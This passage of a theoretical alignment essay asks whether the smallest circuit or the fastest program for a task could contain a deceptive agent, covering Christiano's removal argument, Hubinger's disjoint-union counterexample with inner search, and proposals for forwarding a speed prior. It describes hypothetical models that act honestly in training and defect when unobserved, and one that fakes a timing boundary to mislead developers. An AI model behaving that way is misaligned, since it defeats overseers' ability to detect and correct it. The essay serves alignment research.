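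The theorems about circuits and programs leave open how much these defences would reduce deception. A direct test would be to train models that differ only in depth, size or permitted reasoning length, give them the same opportunities to misbehave unobserved, and compare how often they do. The models would also have to perform equally well on the task, since a weaker model may behave honestly only because it can't plan a deception.

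## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

It would help to know whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive, even if training never finds it. In the May 2018 forum post *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other aim. The post's example is the smallest circuit that predicts Christiano's behaviour to a given accuracy. The term "daemon" covers both the agent inside a malign hypothesis and a deceptive model.

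Christiano blamed the universal prior's malign hypotheses on "too much compute", and suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid the problem. Christiano thought the question of whether minimal circuits can be deceptive mattered little in itself, because almost every realistic learning method also favours simplicity, but that it was a useful test case. People have unusually strong intuitions about it, and trying to prove or refute them should produce concepts that help with harder problems. Even without a proof, somebody might identify exactly what makes malign agents a concern and show that minimal circuits lack it.

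### Why circuits make the question cleaner

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, a forum post from July 2018, considers a speed prior that penalises a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time, which is Levin's rate. A blind search for a 40-bit answer takes up to 2^40 steps, which adds 40 bits to the penalty, the same as storing the answer. The post assumes that a smarter search needs built-in knowledge, and that the bits needed to store this knowledge exactly offset the bits saved in running time. Under that assumption, an agent that finds the answer never outweighs a program that contains it, but the two can tie.

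That assumption is too strong. A commenter points to linear equations over zeros and ones, which a short, standard method solves quickly. Suppose the required answer is the solution to 10,000 such equations, and a short program can generate the equations. Storing the answer takes 10,000 bits. A 500-bit program that generates and solves the equations needs about 3 × 10^11 steps, which add only 38 bits under a speed prior. The example shows that a speed prior can strongly favour reasoning out an answer over storing it, although this program isn't an agent.

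Counting gates reverses the result. Fixed digits need no gates, because a designer can wire them in as constants. A circuit has no loops, so it can't use the same gate twice on one input, and solving the equations would take hundreds of billions of gates. If some reasoning always reaches the same conclusion, the smallest circuit contains the conclusion but not the reasoning.

### Removing the agent's reasoning

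Christiano's argument that minimal circuits are safe relies on this property. Suppose the smallest circuit for a prediction task contains an agent with some other aim.

1. The agent predicts well only because it has concluded that it should. The circuit therefore has gates that answer the question "should I predict well?" as well as gates that work out the prediction.
2. On every input that counts towards performance, the answer to that question is yes.
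3. Replace the gates that work out this answer with a constant "yes". The predictions on those inputs stay the same.
4. The new circuit has fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest.

The new circuit also can't decide to stop predicting well, because nothing in it makes that decision.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no prediction takes 50,000 gates, deciding whether to cooperate takes 3,000, and working out a false prediction takes 2,000. Four more gates choose between the two predictions:

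output = (cooperate AND honest prediction) OR (NOT cooperate AND false prediction)

If "cooperate" is always true in training, the output there equals the honest prediction. Removing every gate that isn't needed to compute that prediction therefore leaves the training outputs unchanged and shrinks the circuit from 55,004 gates to 50,000.

One part of the argument is certain. A minimal circuit has no gate that takes the same value on every input that counts, because a constant could replace it. This rules out the fast deceptive program described earlier, which tests whether it can factor RSA-2048 and pursues the rewarded goal until it can. The test always fails in training, so the smallest circuit contains neither the test nor the second goal.

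Unfortunately, the same rule removes safeguards. If a check would shut the system down in some dangerous situation, but that situation never arises in training, the check gives the same output throughout training, so a minimal circuit leaves it out too.

The weak point is the assumption that separate gates make the decision. The same gates might help with prediction on some inputs and with scheming on others. One commenter argues that if the agent resembles a neural network, the parts that recognise unfamiliar inputs will also affect its ordinary answers, in ways that look like noise. Removing those parts would then change the ordinary answers.

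An accuracy requirement below 100% might also give an agent some freedom. Another commenter imagines that systems without agents reach at most 97% accuracy, while an agent could reach 99%. The agent could then get an extra 1% of inputs wrong to serve its own aims and still beat the other systems with 98%. But choosing errors deliberately takes gates, and the smallest circuit that reaches 98% makes whichever errors save the most gates.

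### Using what the agent knows

Christiano gives a second reason to expect a smaller circuit. If the agent does real work to solve the problem, that work is a computation inside the larger circuit, which it should be possible to extract. Jessica Taylor explores this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, with an AI that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The AI could think about rockets, or it could simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that works but carries robots that serve them. Taylor finds it odd that asking the aliens would ever help, since the AI itself has computed everything they know.

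In Taylor's toy model, a rocket design works if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, maps it to a string that starts with 100 zeros. Finding a working design by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts. The first bit of the design determines whether it is treacherous. The aliens know a working design of each kind and send the treacherous one. The AI accepts it because it can check that the design works and prefers a treacherous rocket to a useless one. If the AI could read the aliens' knowledge directly, it would ignore their message and choose the harmless design.

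Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to trying every possible way of extracting that knowledge, but it favours the harmless design only if that design takes fewer gates. In the toy model, both designs are strings of constants, so neither needs any gates. If the task tests only whether the rocket works, a circuit that outputs the treacherous design is just as small, so the smallest circuit can still output a design containing a trap even if the agent that made the design has been removed.

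Taylor later doubted that the idea holds in general. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, Taylor suggests that the most efficient agents will contain sub-agents with other aims and will use resources to control them, much as a whale's body has to control cancer. In a deep hierarchy, this could take a lot of resources. If every level uses 10% more for security and the increases multiply, ten levels raise total resource use about 2.6-fold. If the smallest circuit for some task did contain sub-agents, it would control them only as much as good training performance required.

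### What counts as an agent

Christiano considered the lack of definitions the most serious difficulty. Nobody has precisely defined "daemon", "optimisation", or the ordinary kind of problem that the claim should cover. He expected work on the question to produce better concepts.

One commenter proposes that a circuit contains a daemon if it optimises more than the task requires, then gives a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict a strong chess program that plays a random move 5% of the time. The smallest accurate circuit will always predict the program's preferred move instead of memorising the random ones. Its predictions are therefore better chess than the play it was meant to predict, so the definition wrongly counts this harmless circuit as containing a daemon.

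Christiano replied that a proof would probably have to exclude problems that have agents built into them. Another commenter gave an example of such a problem, in which the input describes any computer program, up to an enormous length, and the required output is a record of the program's first 10^100 steps. If the input describes a program that simulates a person, even the smallest circuit for this task has to simulate that person. But excluding such problems would greatly narrow the result, and would seem to rule out Christiano's own example of predicting a person.

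### Agents that nobody can find

*Open question* also describes an obstacle to proving the claim. The natural proof would give a procedure that takes any circuit containing an agent and returns a smaller one that performs equally well. However, cryptographers can obfuscate a circuit by rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can work out how. If the agent's reasoning is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can separate it from the useful computation. Christiano concludes that the claim can't be proved by giving an efficient procedure, which rules out most of the obvious strategies.

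Checking for constant gates wouldn't solve this. A crude disguise might split the agent's decision between two wires whose values look random but always differ in training. The check would miss both wires but catch any gate that recombined them, and a well-obfuscated circuit would have no such gate.

This makes the claim harder to prove but doesn't refute it. One commenter points out that every obfuscated circuit comes from a plain one, which is presumably no larger. If the plain circuit can be made smaller, the obfuscated one is not minimal either. Christiano agreed and gave this as a reason to believe the claim. But a proof can't treat obfuscated circuits as a special case, because no clear line separates them from circuits that are merely tangled. Even if the claim is true, it may not give engineers a way to clean up a particular circuit.

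### A simulated person with time to spare

Some commenters thought they could already refute the claim. In one proposed counterexample, the task is to predict what a person will say after thinking about a question for n steps, where n is at most, say, 100. An obvious solution chains 100 copies of a circuit that simulates one step, then adds a selector that picks out the person's answer after step n. If each step takes 10,000 gates and answers are 200 bits long, the chain takes a million gates and the selector about 60,000.

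A smaller circuit omits the selector and always outputs the answer after step 100. It is equally accurate if the person never changes an answer after step n. A person who wanted to exploit this could leave the answer unchanged on any question that might come from training, and use the steps after n (90 of them if n is 10) to scheme on questions that clearly did not.

Another commenter asks why an even smaller circuit couldn't simulate a single step and output the result. That would work if one step were enough for every question, so the counterexample needs some questions that take all 100 steps.

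The task already contained the person, so the circuit did not add an agent. But minimisation did remove the selector, which limited how long the person could think. The selector can be removed only if the person's answers stay fixed. The smaller circuit would be inaccurate if the person kept reconsidering, and accurate but harmless if they stopped at step n. It is dangerous only if the person it simulates is already willing to deceive.

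The example also shows that counting gates penalises an agent only for gates it needs for itself, not for using gates that harder questions need anyway. In this respect a gate count resembles the penalty on maximum computation that Colognese argued against in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*. A penalty on average computation would discourage the person's spare thinking.

### An opponent who plays differently in training

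The other proposed counterexample is a series of games in which a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves. The opponent knows which games the circuit will learn from, and sets a trap in those games by following a strategy whose best reply is easy to beat.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could play rock in 60% of the training games and the other two moves in 20% each. The best reply is paper, which wins 60% of those games and loses 20%. When the later games begin, the opponent switches to scissors and wins every game until the player adapts.

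The commenter who proposed this says the minimal circuit contains the agent that chose the bait. That could be true of a game so complicated that the smallest circuit that predicts the moves has to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, but not of rock-paper-scissors, where a few constants describe the bait completely.

Even then, calling the circuit deceptive seems wrong, because both the agent and the deception come from the task. The circuit fails because a real opponent changed strategy, and an honest predictor trained on the same games could make the same mistake. If the simulated opponent had different aims, the circuit's forecasts of that opponent's moves would change, but no agent inside the circuit would be choosing forecasts to serve itself. The smallest circuit would even leave out the opponent's later switch to scissors, since the switch never happens in training.

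Hubinger later proposed a different kind of counterexample, in which the circuit itself searches for a model to use, and Christiano found it reasonably convincing.

### Upstream and downstream agents

A comment about human evolution led Christiano to narrow the original claim. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people don't usually decide what to do by calculating how many descendants they will leave. They want things such as tasty food and friends, which helped their ancestors reproduce. According to the commenter, working everything out from the single aim of reproduction would have taken too much computation. The smallest circuit that reproduced as successfully as humans in some range of environments might pursue food and friends directly for the same reason, and it would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

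Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of agent by how their goals relate to X, which stands for whatever training rewards. An upstream agent pursues something that leads to X in training, as eating well leads to having descendants. A downstream agent pursues something that X leads to, such as its own survival, and infers that it should produce X. An upstream agent with the wrong goal is an example of goal misgeneralisation, while a downstream agent that would abandon X when conditions change is a deceptive model.

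The removal argument applies only to downstream agents, because an upstream agent doesn't reason about whether to produce X. Minimisation may even create upstream agents. For example, a cleaning robot might reason that people want clean floors and that vacuuming cleans floors, so it should vacuum. If vacuuming is the right choice throughout training, a smaller circuit can skip the reasoning and just vacuum, but it will then also vacuum when it shouldn't, such as when somebody has dropped a wedding ring on the carpet.

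Christiano considered upstream agents more likely but much easier to deal with. Developers can test them in many situations and keep retraining them, so that they never face a large change all at once. A downstream agent is harder to catch, because it looks for the first opportunity to defect unnoticed. Another commenter was less optimistic about upstream agents, because developers may not know how to fix a fault that wider tests reveal, and a less careful project may overtake them in the meantime.

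Christiano acknowledged that the distinction between upstream and downstream agents is not sharp. An upstream agent that becomes more capable might notice that training rewards something other than its goal, and start doing what training rewards so that its goal isn't changed. It would then be a downstream agent, though with the same goal. The removal argument gives some reason to expect that the smallest circuit wouldn't do this, because the pretence takes reasoning that a smaller circuit could leave out.

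### Finding the smallest circuit

In practice, developers can't train a system by finding the smallest circuit for its task. There are up to 2^24,000 circuits with 24 inputs and 1,000 gates, far too many to try one by one, and there is probably no general shortcut.

Computer scientists call the basic version of this task the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. The problem is to decide, given a function's output for every possible input and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. The standard evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Jackman's *XOR-SE in PTIME* reported in March 2026 that nobody knew whether the basic version was NP-hard.

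Training data, however, give the right output for only some inputs, so in the relevant version of the problem the circuit must produce the required outputs on a list of inputs and can do anything on the rest. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, showed that this version is NP-hard, and so is the version in which a function has several output bits and its outputs are specified for every input.

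These proofs do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026. The first hardness proof for tables with missing entries did assume it, but a later proof does not, according to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm for 3-SAT, which still takes more than polynomial time. The P versus NP question, whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution, was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the smallest circuit may still be easy to find for some tasks.

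Real training will therefore usually leave a circuit larger than necessary. By the removal argument, though, if a circuit has m more gates than the smallest one, an agent's removable reasoning can take up at most m gates. In the earlier example, the smallest circuit had 50,000 gates and the agent added 5,004. Training that came within 10% of the minimum would leave at most 5,000 extra gates, which would exclude that agent but not one that needed 5,000 or fewer. Jacot's much looser bound for residual networks would exclude neither.

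## Small circuits that learn to search for models

The removal argument applies to an agent that has gates of its own, which a smaller circuit could leave out. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019) describes a circuit to which the argument may not apply. This circuit contains a learning process that searches over models by testing them on the data in its input, then runs the best one. If that model is an agent, it exists only as a pattern of values passing through general-purpose gates, which run other models on other inputs. Constants can't replace those gates because their values vary with the input.

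Hubinger's example of a suitable task is classifying an image using labelled examples supplied with it. People solve such problems with machine learning, and Hubinger finds it plausible that the smallest circuit that solves a large collection of them would do the same.

### From many tasks to one

The formal argument treats a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for choosing the starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action. Write V(T, π) for the total reward that circuit π can expect on task T. The argument assumes two things:

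1. For some set of n tasks and some required score B, the smallest circuit that averages at least B over the set works by searching for a model and running it. Call this circuit L.
2. On one of these tasks, T_bad, the model that L finds and runs is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into a single task, T*, by a disjoint union:

- Its states are all the states of all the tasks, labelled so that no two tasks share one.
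- Each state keeps its old actions and rewards, and no action leads from one task to another.
- A run starts by picking one of the n tasks with equal probability, then a starting state by that task's own rule.
- The required score is still B.

Because each task comes up with probability 1/n,

V(T*, π) = [V(T₁, π) + … + V(Tₙ, π)] / n

A circuit that scores 90, 80 and 70 on three tasks therefore scores 80 on the combined task. A circuit reaches B on T* exactly when it averages B over the original set, so L, the smallest circuit that averages B over the set, is also the smallest that reaches B on T*. L runs a deceptive model in the states that came from T_bad, so the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive on part of its task.

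The step from many tasks to one is a proof, apart from two details. First, if two of the original tasks shared a state, the labels would give circuits information that L did not have, and a smaller circuit might use it. This doesn't affect the image example, where the labelled examples already identify the task. Second, if several circuits tie for smallest, the proof shows only that the same circuits tie on T*, so an honest one could be among them.

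Everything else rests on the assumptions. A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* points out that the proof uses no property of deception. Replace "deceptive" with "bad at chess" and every line still holds. Nor does the proof use the fact that L searches. What it establishes is that two open problems are equivalent:

- Is there a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is deceptive on at least one of them?
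- Is there a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the disjoint union shows that the answer to the second is also yes. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than the post suggests, and said the story about search is there to make the assumptions believable. So the case against minimal circuits depends on how believable that story is.

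The example also uses "deceptive" in a broad sense, which Hubinger's post applies to any system that fails malignly in new situations. The circuit as a whole has no hidden aim, and in a sense it tries to find a good model and run it. Only the model it finds is deceptive in the narrower sense of having a hidden aim. The distinction matters little to anyone who relies on the output.

### Why a cheap search can find an expensive model

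One might expect a preference for small circuits to make the inner search prefer small models too. The arithmetic of search shows why it may not. A search that tries n candidates needs about

n × (m + f + l) + f*

gates, where m gates produce a candidate, f run it on the examples, l score it, and f* run the winner. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, with m = 100, f = 55,000, l = 900 and f* = 55,000. The total is 56,055,000 gates, of which the winner accounts for 0.1%.

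Suppose the search has found a deceptive model that works, and that an honest model would take 5,000 fewer gates. Looking at even one more candidate would add 56,000 gates, so the smallest circuit stops searching as soon as its score is good enough.

Even the saving of 5,000 gates is doubtful. A circuit's gates are fixed in advance, while the winning model changes with the input. If some other input needs a model of 55,000 gates, the circuit must have room for it, so using a smaller model on this input doesn't make the circuit smaller.

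The preference for small circuits limits how large the inner models can be. A program that simulates a universe won't fit into 55,000 gates, or into any circuit that people could build. This limit matters for the second assumption, which Hubinger supports by suggesting that real data mostly favour simple explanations, so a fast learning process would have to favour simple models, and the simplest models may be malign. But the usual argument for that conclusion allows programs unlimited running time. Under a tight size limit, the remaining danger is a compact agent that understands its situation well enough to deceive, and no one has shown that such an agent would be the easiest model to find.

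### Whether the smallest circuit would search at all

The assumption that L searches has attracted more criticism. Another commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* asks why the smallest circuit wouldn't just contain the results of the search. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program themselves, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that a person could write. If minimisation removes wasted reasoning about deception, it should also remove the search and keep its results. The circuit could work out which task it faces and then use the stored solution.

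Hubinger's reply depends on the number of tasks. Each stored solution adds gates, whereas a learner can use the same gates for every task because the examples arrive as input. If a stored solution takes 100 gates and the learner takes a million, the learner is the smaller circuit once there are more than 10,000 tasks.

The commenter concludes that the real rival is a collection of very good rules of thumb that solve problems directly, rather than a table or a search. Hubinger's example of a task that calls for search is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped (convex) function, which gradient descent does by moving downhill repeatedly. But if the function has the form ax² + bx + c, a formula gives the lowest point, −b/2a, without any search. A direct method like this could delay the point at which learning wins. For example, it might take 300,000 gates and handle 95% of the tasks,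 with the circuit storing solutions for the rest at 100 gates each.

| Number of tasks | Gates to store every solution | Gates for the direct method and stored exceptions | Gates for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 305,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 350,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 5,300,000 | 1,000,000 |

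The learner is now the smaller circuit only above 140,000 tasks. If the direct method handled every task, the learner would never be smaller. So a large number of tasks rules out a plain table, but it doesn't show that search is the best alternative.

Whether storing answers takes fewer gates than searching for them also depends on the length of the input. A table that covers every possible input of m bits has 2^m entries, while a program that runs for t steps can be turned into a circuit of at most about t² gates. With 40-bit inputs, a search of a million steps takes roughly as many gates as the table has entries. An input that includes a set of labelled images runs to many thousands of bits, and no table could cover all the possibilities. The commenter replies that a table wouldn't have to, because any real system meets only finitely many inputs. In a predictable environment, a table needs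 only the best sequence of actions, not a response to every state that might have arisen.

A circuit could also combine stored answers with search. Complete tables of chess endgames can take up petabytes, but a program of a few kilobytes can calculate them. A system with limits on both size and time might store the most common endgames and compute the others as needed. The smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks could well be a similar mixture. It wouldn't necessarily be safe, because the argument holds if the search finds a deceptive model on even one task.

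### Storing and learning in trained networks

Experiments on transformers show something like the move from storing to learning, although a trained transformer is not a minimal circuit. The networks learn from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained networks with two ideal predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that works out each new task from its examples. The settings include predicting draws from an urn and continuing a linear relationship. Across settings, networks trained on few different tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the one that works out each task.

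*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines when a network learns a general solution and when it memorises, using sequences generated by different random chains. With a limited number of chains, a network could learn the general solution first and later outperform it on particular chains by memorising them. The paper measures the delay between the two and hypothesises that above some critical number of chains, the network never starts to memorise.

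Both results fit Hubinger's expectation that more tasks favour learning over storing, but they do little to support the rest of the argument. Estimating an urn's contents takes some counting, which doesn't involve selecting among models that could contain an agent.

Hubinger also thinks that search could arise without anyone designing tasks for it. The 2019 post cites Ortega and colleagues, who argued that year that a system of limited capacity can learn to learn even when all its data come from a single source. A commenter objects that their proof concerns the training data, showing only that one source can be equivalent to several, and doesn't address whether the trained model searches. Hubinger accepts this description of the proof but replies that a system that has learned a learning algorithm has learned a kind of search.

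*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes the contrary case. The post defines search as evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Programmers like search because it makes programs short, but training a neural network doesn't reward short programs much. Training adjusts the weights of a computation of fixed size, which in the post's example is at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Any computation used to try candidates is then unavailable for a better direct solution.

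On those figures, the network can perform five billion operations. If trying one candidate takes ten million operations, the network can try 500 candidates or use a single direct method 500 times as large. The direct method will often be better. The post makes an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where search wastes little.

In a comment, the post's writer says that it mostly doesn't conflict with Hubinger's argument. Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation can completely rule out deception, and one task where it fails would show that it can't. The post is about what normally happens in modern networks. Its writer expects that a similar proof would work for networks with small weights, which training does favour. The disagreement is therefore about whether search is efficient.

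Critics of the post reply that trying candidates one by one is only the crudest form of search. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and drawing analogies, and they consider few complete solutions. One critic would define search as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. That definition makes the post's argument much weaker, because a general method could be efficient enough to fit within the budget. The broader definition also seems closer to what Hubinger needs, because the danger comes from a circuit that builds a new model for each input, whether it compares 500 candidates or constructs one in a few steps.

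### Whether the preference for small circuits is to blame

Christiano finds Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but thinks it leaves open whether minimising circuit size can create deception by itself. In Hubinger's example, the inner search produces the deceptive model, and minimisation may only have selected a circuit that contains a search. If minimisation never creates deception by itself, developers could try to make the inner search choose small circuits too.

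Christiano sketches how this might work. Suppose developers had a training method, called safe search here, that penalised computation, performed as well as ordinary training and never produced deceptive models. Suppose they used it to train a system that makes long-range forecasts, which people can't check directly. To make a forecast, the system might run an ordinary, unsafe search for an inner model and report what that model predicts. The people who judge the forecast would know that the inner model did well on past examples, but they would also know why safe search is better. If a model found by safe search would predict something different, they would trust that prediction more and give the forecast from the unsafe search a lower score. Training would then push the system towards using safe search internally.

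This works only if the judges can tell what kind of search the system ran, which may be hard when the search is encoded in a network's weights. If the safe inner search takes more computation than the unsafe one, the penalty on the outer system favours the unsafe one, so the judges' scores also have to outweigh that penalty. Christiano thought it was totally unclear whether the method could apply at every level, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't make people give up on penalising computation.

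### The forwarding problem

Hubinger calls the remaining difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". The aim is that when designers use a prior to choose among systems that search, the highest-ranked system uses the same prior in its own search. The same should hold for any searching system that this inner search finds, and so on at each further level.

In the summer of 2022, a researcher whom Hubinger mentored tried several approaches and reported that roughly none of them worked. The simplest failure involves a search that interleaves programs.

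Such a search lists all programs from shortest to longest. In each round it adds the next program on the list and runs every program it has added for one more step. It stops when a program finishes and fits all the examples. A program in position k that needs s steps finishes in about round k + s. Adding more programs per round favours fast programs over short ones, because long programs start running sooner.

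Suppose an honest program is 12 bits long, which puts it at about position 4,096, and takes 500 steps. Suppose also that an agent's program is 10 bits long, which puts it at about position 1,024, and takes 3,000 steps.

| Programs added per round | Honest program finishes | Agent's program finishes | Total steps before the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | round 4,596 | round 4,024 | 8.1 million |
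| 10 | round 910 | round 3,102 | 4.1 million |

The search that adds ten programs per round does less work and finds the honest program, so preferring searches that do less work has the right effect here, but this depends on the numbers. At the best possible rate for finding a given program, the total work is about 2 × k × s, so the search that does the least work finds the program with the lowest product of position (k) and steps (s). Since position roughly doubles with each extra bit, this is the program with the lowest length plus log time, as in Levin's Kt. If an agent is two bits shorter than the honest program, the search finds the agent instead unless it takes more than four times as many steps. However heavily the designers penalise the computation of the whole search, with interleaving the penalty on each program is only one bit per doubling of its running time, which is too weak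 to stop the slow malign programs in the earlier examples.

This calculation covers one task. With many tasks, the same rate has to apply to all of them, and a slight change in the rate can switch the result from one program to a completely different one, so the 2022 project reached no general conclusion about interleaving. A strong preference for speed would also probably favour a better-informed search, which tries promising programs first and wouldn't need to interleave.

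### Trees, discounts and explicit choices

Another proposal restricts circuits to trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one place, although the circuit's inputs can go to several. Hubinger's construction works because one part of a circuit can serve many tasks without being the smallest solution to any of them. The project argued informally that tasks could not share parts of a tree, so the smallest tree for a set of tasks would have to contain the smallest tree for each.

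Trees are wasteful because they recompute a result every time they use it. If each of 20 stages uses the previous stage's result twice, an ordinary circuit needs 20 stages, while a tree needs about a million. Restricting circuits to trees would also favour lookup tables, since each extra hypothesis makes a tree larger and reusing results can't reduce the number of gates.

The informal argument also has a gap, because tasks can share gates in a tree if an input specifies the task. For example, suppose a tree has 20 inputs and 20 more that select some of the first 20, and each task is to say whether an odd number of the selected inputs are on. There are over a million such tasks, one for each selection. A tree of 39 gates solves them all without containing a million separate solutions, using 20 gates to apply the selection and 19 to combine the results. Even the severe restriction to trees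 may therefore not provide the guarantee.

In the search with 1,000 candidates, the winner made up only 0.1% of the total. Designers could make the winner's own computation matter more by changing what the penalty counts. They could provide a tool that runs and scores candidates, and count very little of the tool's computation. If they counted none of it, the total in that example would fall to 155,000 gates, of which 55,000 run the winner. But the other 100,000 produce candidates, so the penalty would then mainly favour models that are easy to produce, which probably means simple ones. A system might also disguise other calculations as candidates so that they count for less.

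The project's most direct proposal was to have the system report when it is going to search. One output indicates whether the system is answering the question itself or writing a program to answer it. If it writes a program, that program has the same two options. The penalty applies only to the last program in the chain, which gives the answer.

It is hard to choose what to show the system when it writes the program. If it sees the question, it can work out the answer with unlimited, unpenalised computation and write a program that prints it. That program is as fast as possible, and the penalty has no effect on the reasoning that produced the answer. If the system doesn't see the question, it can't tailor the program to it, which was the reason for searching. A partial hint about the question might work, but the project didn't find one that did. Penalising the earlier stages a little would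 limit how much computation they use, but they could still exclude the fastest programs from consideration.

The project also did not show that a prior that forwards itself exists. Standard existence theorems usually require that a small change in the outer prior cause only a small change in the inner one, but here a small change can make a completely different search rank first.

### Measuring the winner from outside

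A proposal from December 2022 aims to penalise the winning model without requiring the system to reveal it. Developers stop a trained system after it has answered a question and retrain copies to give a different answer within shorter and shorter time limits. If the system had been trying candidate models in turn, a copy with slightly too little time should fall back on the best earlier candidate. The time limit at which this happens marks where the winner began, and subtraction gives the winner's running time. The developers then add a penalty on that time to the training loss.

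Finding the boundary for a winner that runs for a million steps would take about 21 rounds of retraining for each question on which the developers apply the penalty. The proposal presents this as a theoretical example, not a practical method. It also assumes that the retrained copies search in the same order as the original, and it fails if the system interleaves its candidates. A deceptive model could arrange its computation to create a false boundary, so that the developers measured only the last part of the computation. Random time limits might expose this, but the developers would then be competing with a model that was already trying to deceive them.

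A critic argued in 2024 that this line of work has little to do with deep learning, which doesn't choose among circuits of different sizes. Hubinger replied that the analysis is easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size, but the critic disputed this. Hubinger had once thought a prior on circuits might rule out deception, but by then he no longer thought so and expected to learn more from experiments on trained models than from theory.

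## Networks trained to answer any question about the world

Scientist AI's inference network has the single, very broad task of estimating the probability of any answer Y given any question X. Hubinger's argument against minimal circuits requires a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for them searches for a model and runs it. Breadth alone does not make such a search necessary, even though questions about the whole world might seem varied enough to require one.

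### Averaging over theories

The correct answer to a question is the posterior predictive, an average over theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | X, D) · P(Y | X, T), over all theories T

Here D is the training data, and X is whatever the question assumes. The weights depend on X as well as D, because a question's assumptions count as evidence within that question. Suppose theory A has 99% of the weight and theory B has 1%. If a question assumes an event with probability 0.1% under A and 50% under B, B's weight within that question rises to 83%. A malign theory that hardly matters for ordinary questions could therefore dominate the answer to an unusual one.

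Each theory also leaves many facts open, and its prediction is a sum over all the ways those facts could turn out. Repeating this calculation for every question would be far too slow. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, during training, by training a neural network on many questions so that it can quickly estimate the answer to a new one.

### Twenty statements and 23 billion questions

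A small example shows what such a network has to compute. Take two statements, that it rained and that the road is wet, with these probabilities for the four combinations:

| | Road wet | Road dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| No rain | 0.08 | 0.72 |

If the road is wet, the probability of rain is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. We can use the four numbers to answer six questions: how likely rain is when the road is wet, dry or unobserved, and how likely the road is to be wet when it rained, when it didn't, or when we don't know whether it rained.

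With 20 statements, each question is about one of them, and each of the other 19 is given as true, given as false or left out. That makes 20 × 3^19 questions, or about 23 billion. The table of joint probabilities has only 2^20 entries, or about a million, and each entry can already be an average over all the theories.

A simple routine gets any answer from this table by folding it in half once for each statement. If the question gives the statement as true, the routine keeps the half in which it is true. If the question gives it as false, the routine keeps the other half, and if the question leaves it out, the routine adds the two halves together. After 20 folds, one number remains. The routine does this once for X and Y together and once for X alone, then divides the first result by the second.

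With 32-bit entries, selecting and adding two numbers takes about 224 gates. Each set of folds needs about a million such steps, so the two sets take roughly 470 million gates, and the division adds a few thousand. A plain table of all 23 billion answers would need about 50 times as many gates, even at one gate per answer.

There are therefore too many questions for a circuit to store the answers. But the folding circuit handles every task directly, without proposing models, testing them or running the best one, so a circuit that learns has no advantage in size. The smallest circuit might be smaller still if the table has regularities to exploit, but the number of questions is no reason to expect that circuit to search.

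### When the table is too large

With 300 statements, the table would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than Lloyd's estimate of 10^90 bits for the observable universe, so the network has to approximate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that accurate prediction at this scale requires learning general structure, such as Newton's laws or theories about how chemicals or social groups interact, rather than memorising facts.

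Structure in how the statements depend on each other can make a direct method possible again. If each of the 300 statements depends directly on at most three others, 2,400 numbers are enough to describe all the joint probabilities. When the dependencies form a chain or a tree, a short routine can compute exact answers from those numbers. When the dependencies are more complex, exact answers can again take exponential time, and the network has to use rules of thumb or sampling.

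In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a component called the Explainer samples small sets of unobserved statements that may help to explain a question. The network estimates their probabilities, and the system averages the resulting answers. This is safer than relying on a single selected explanation, because an explanation with 1% of the weight can move the average by at most one percentage point. But if only one explanation in a million fits the evidence, blind sampling would need about a million attempts to find it. The system therefore has to learn which explanations to try, and because the few that fit then determine the answer, averaging them is not very different from selecting a model.

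Some questions also contain a learning problem of their own. For example, X might list 500 readings from an unfamiliar instrument and ask for the next one. The exact answer is still an average over theories of the instrument, but a network with limited computation might do better to find one good model and use it. Hubinger's assumption that the smallest circuit performs a search is most plausible for questions like this. It is harder to see why the search would find a deceptive model, since predicting an instrument doesn't require understanding training or the people who read the forecast. Questions about what a capable person or another AI will do next are more worrying, because answering them well might require a model that reasons as an agent does.

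Nobody has shown which of these methods the smallest circuit would use, and Hubinger's argument requires a deceptive model for only one kind of question.

### One correct answer to every question

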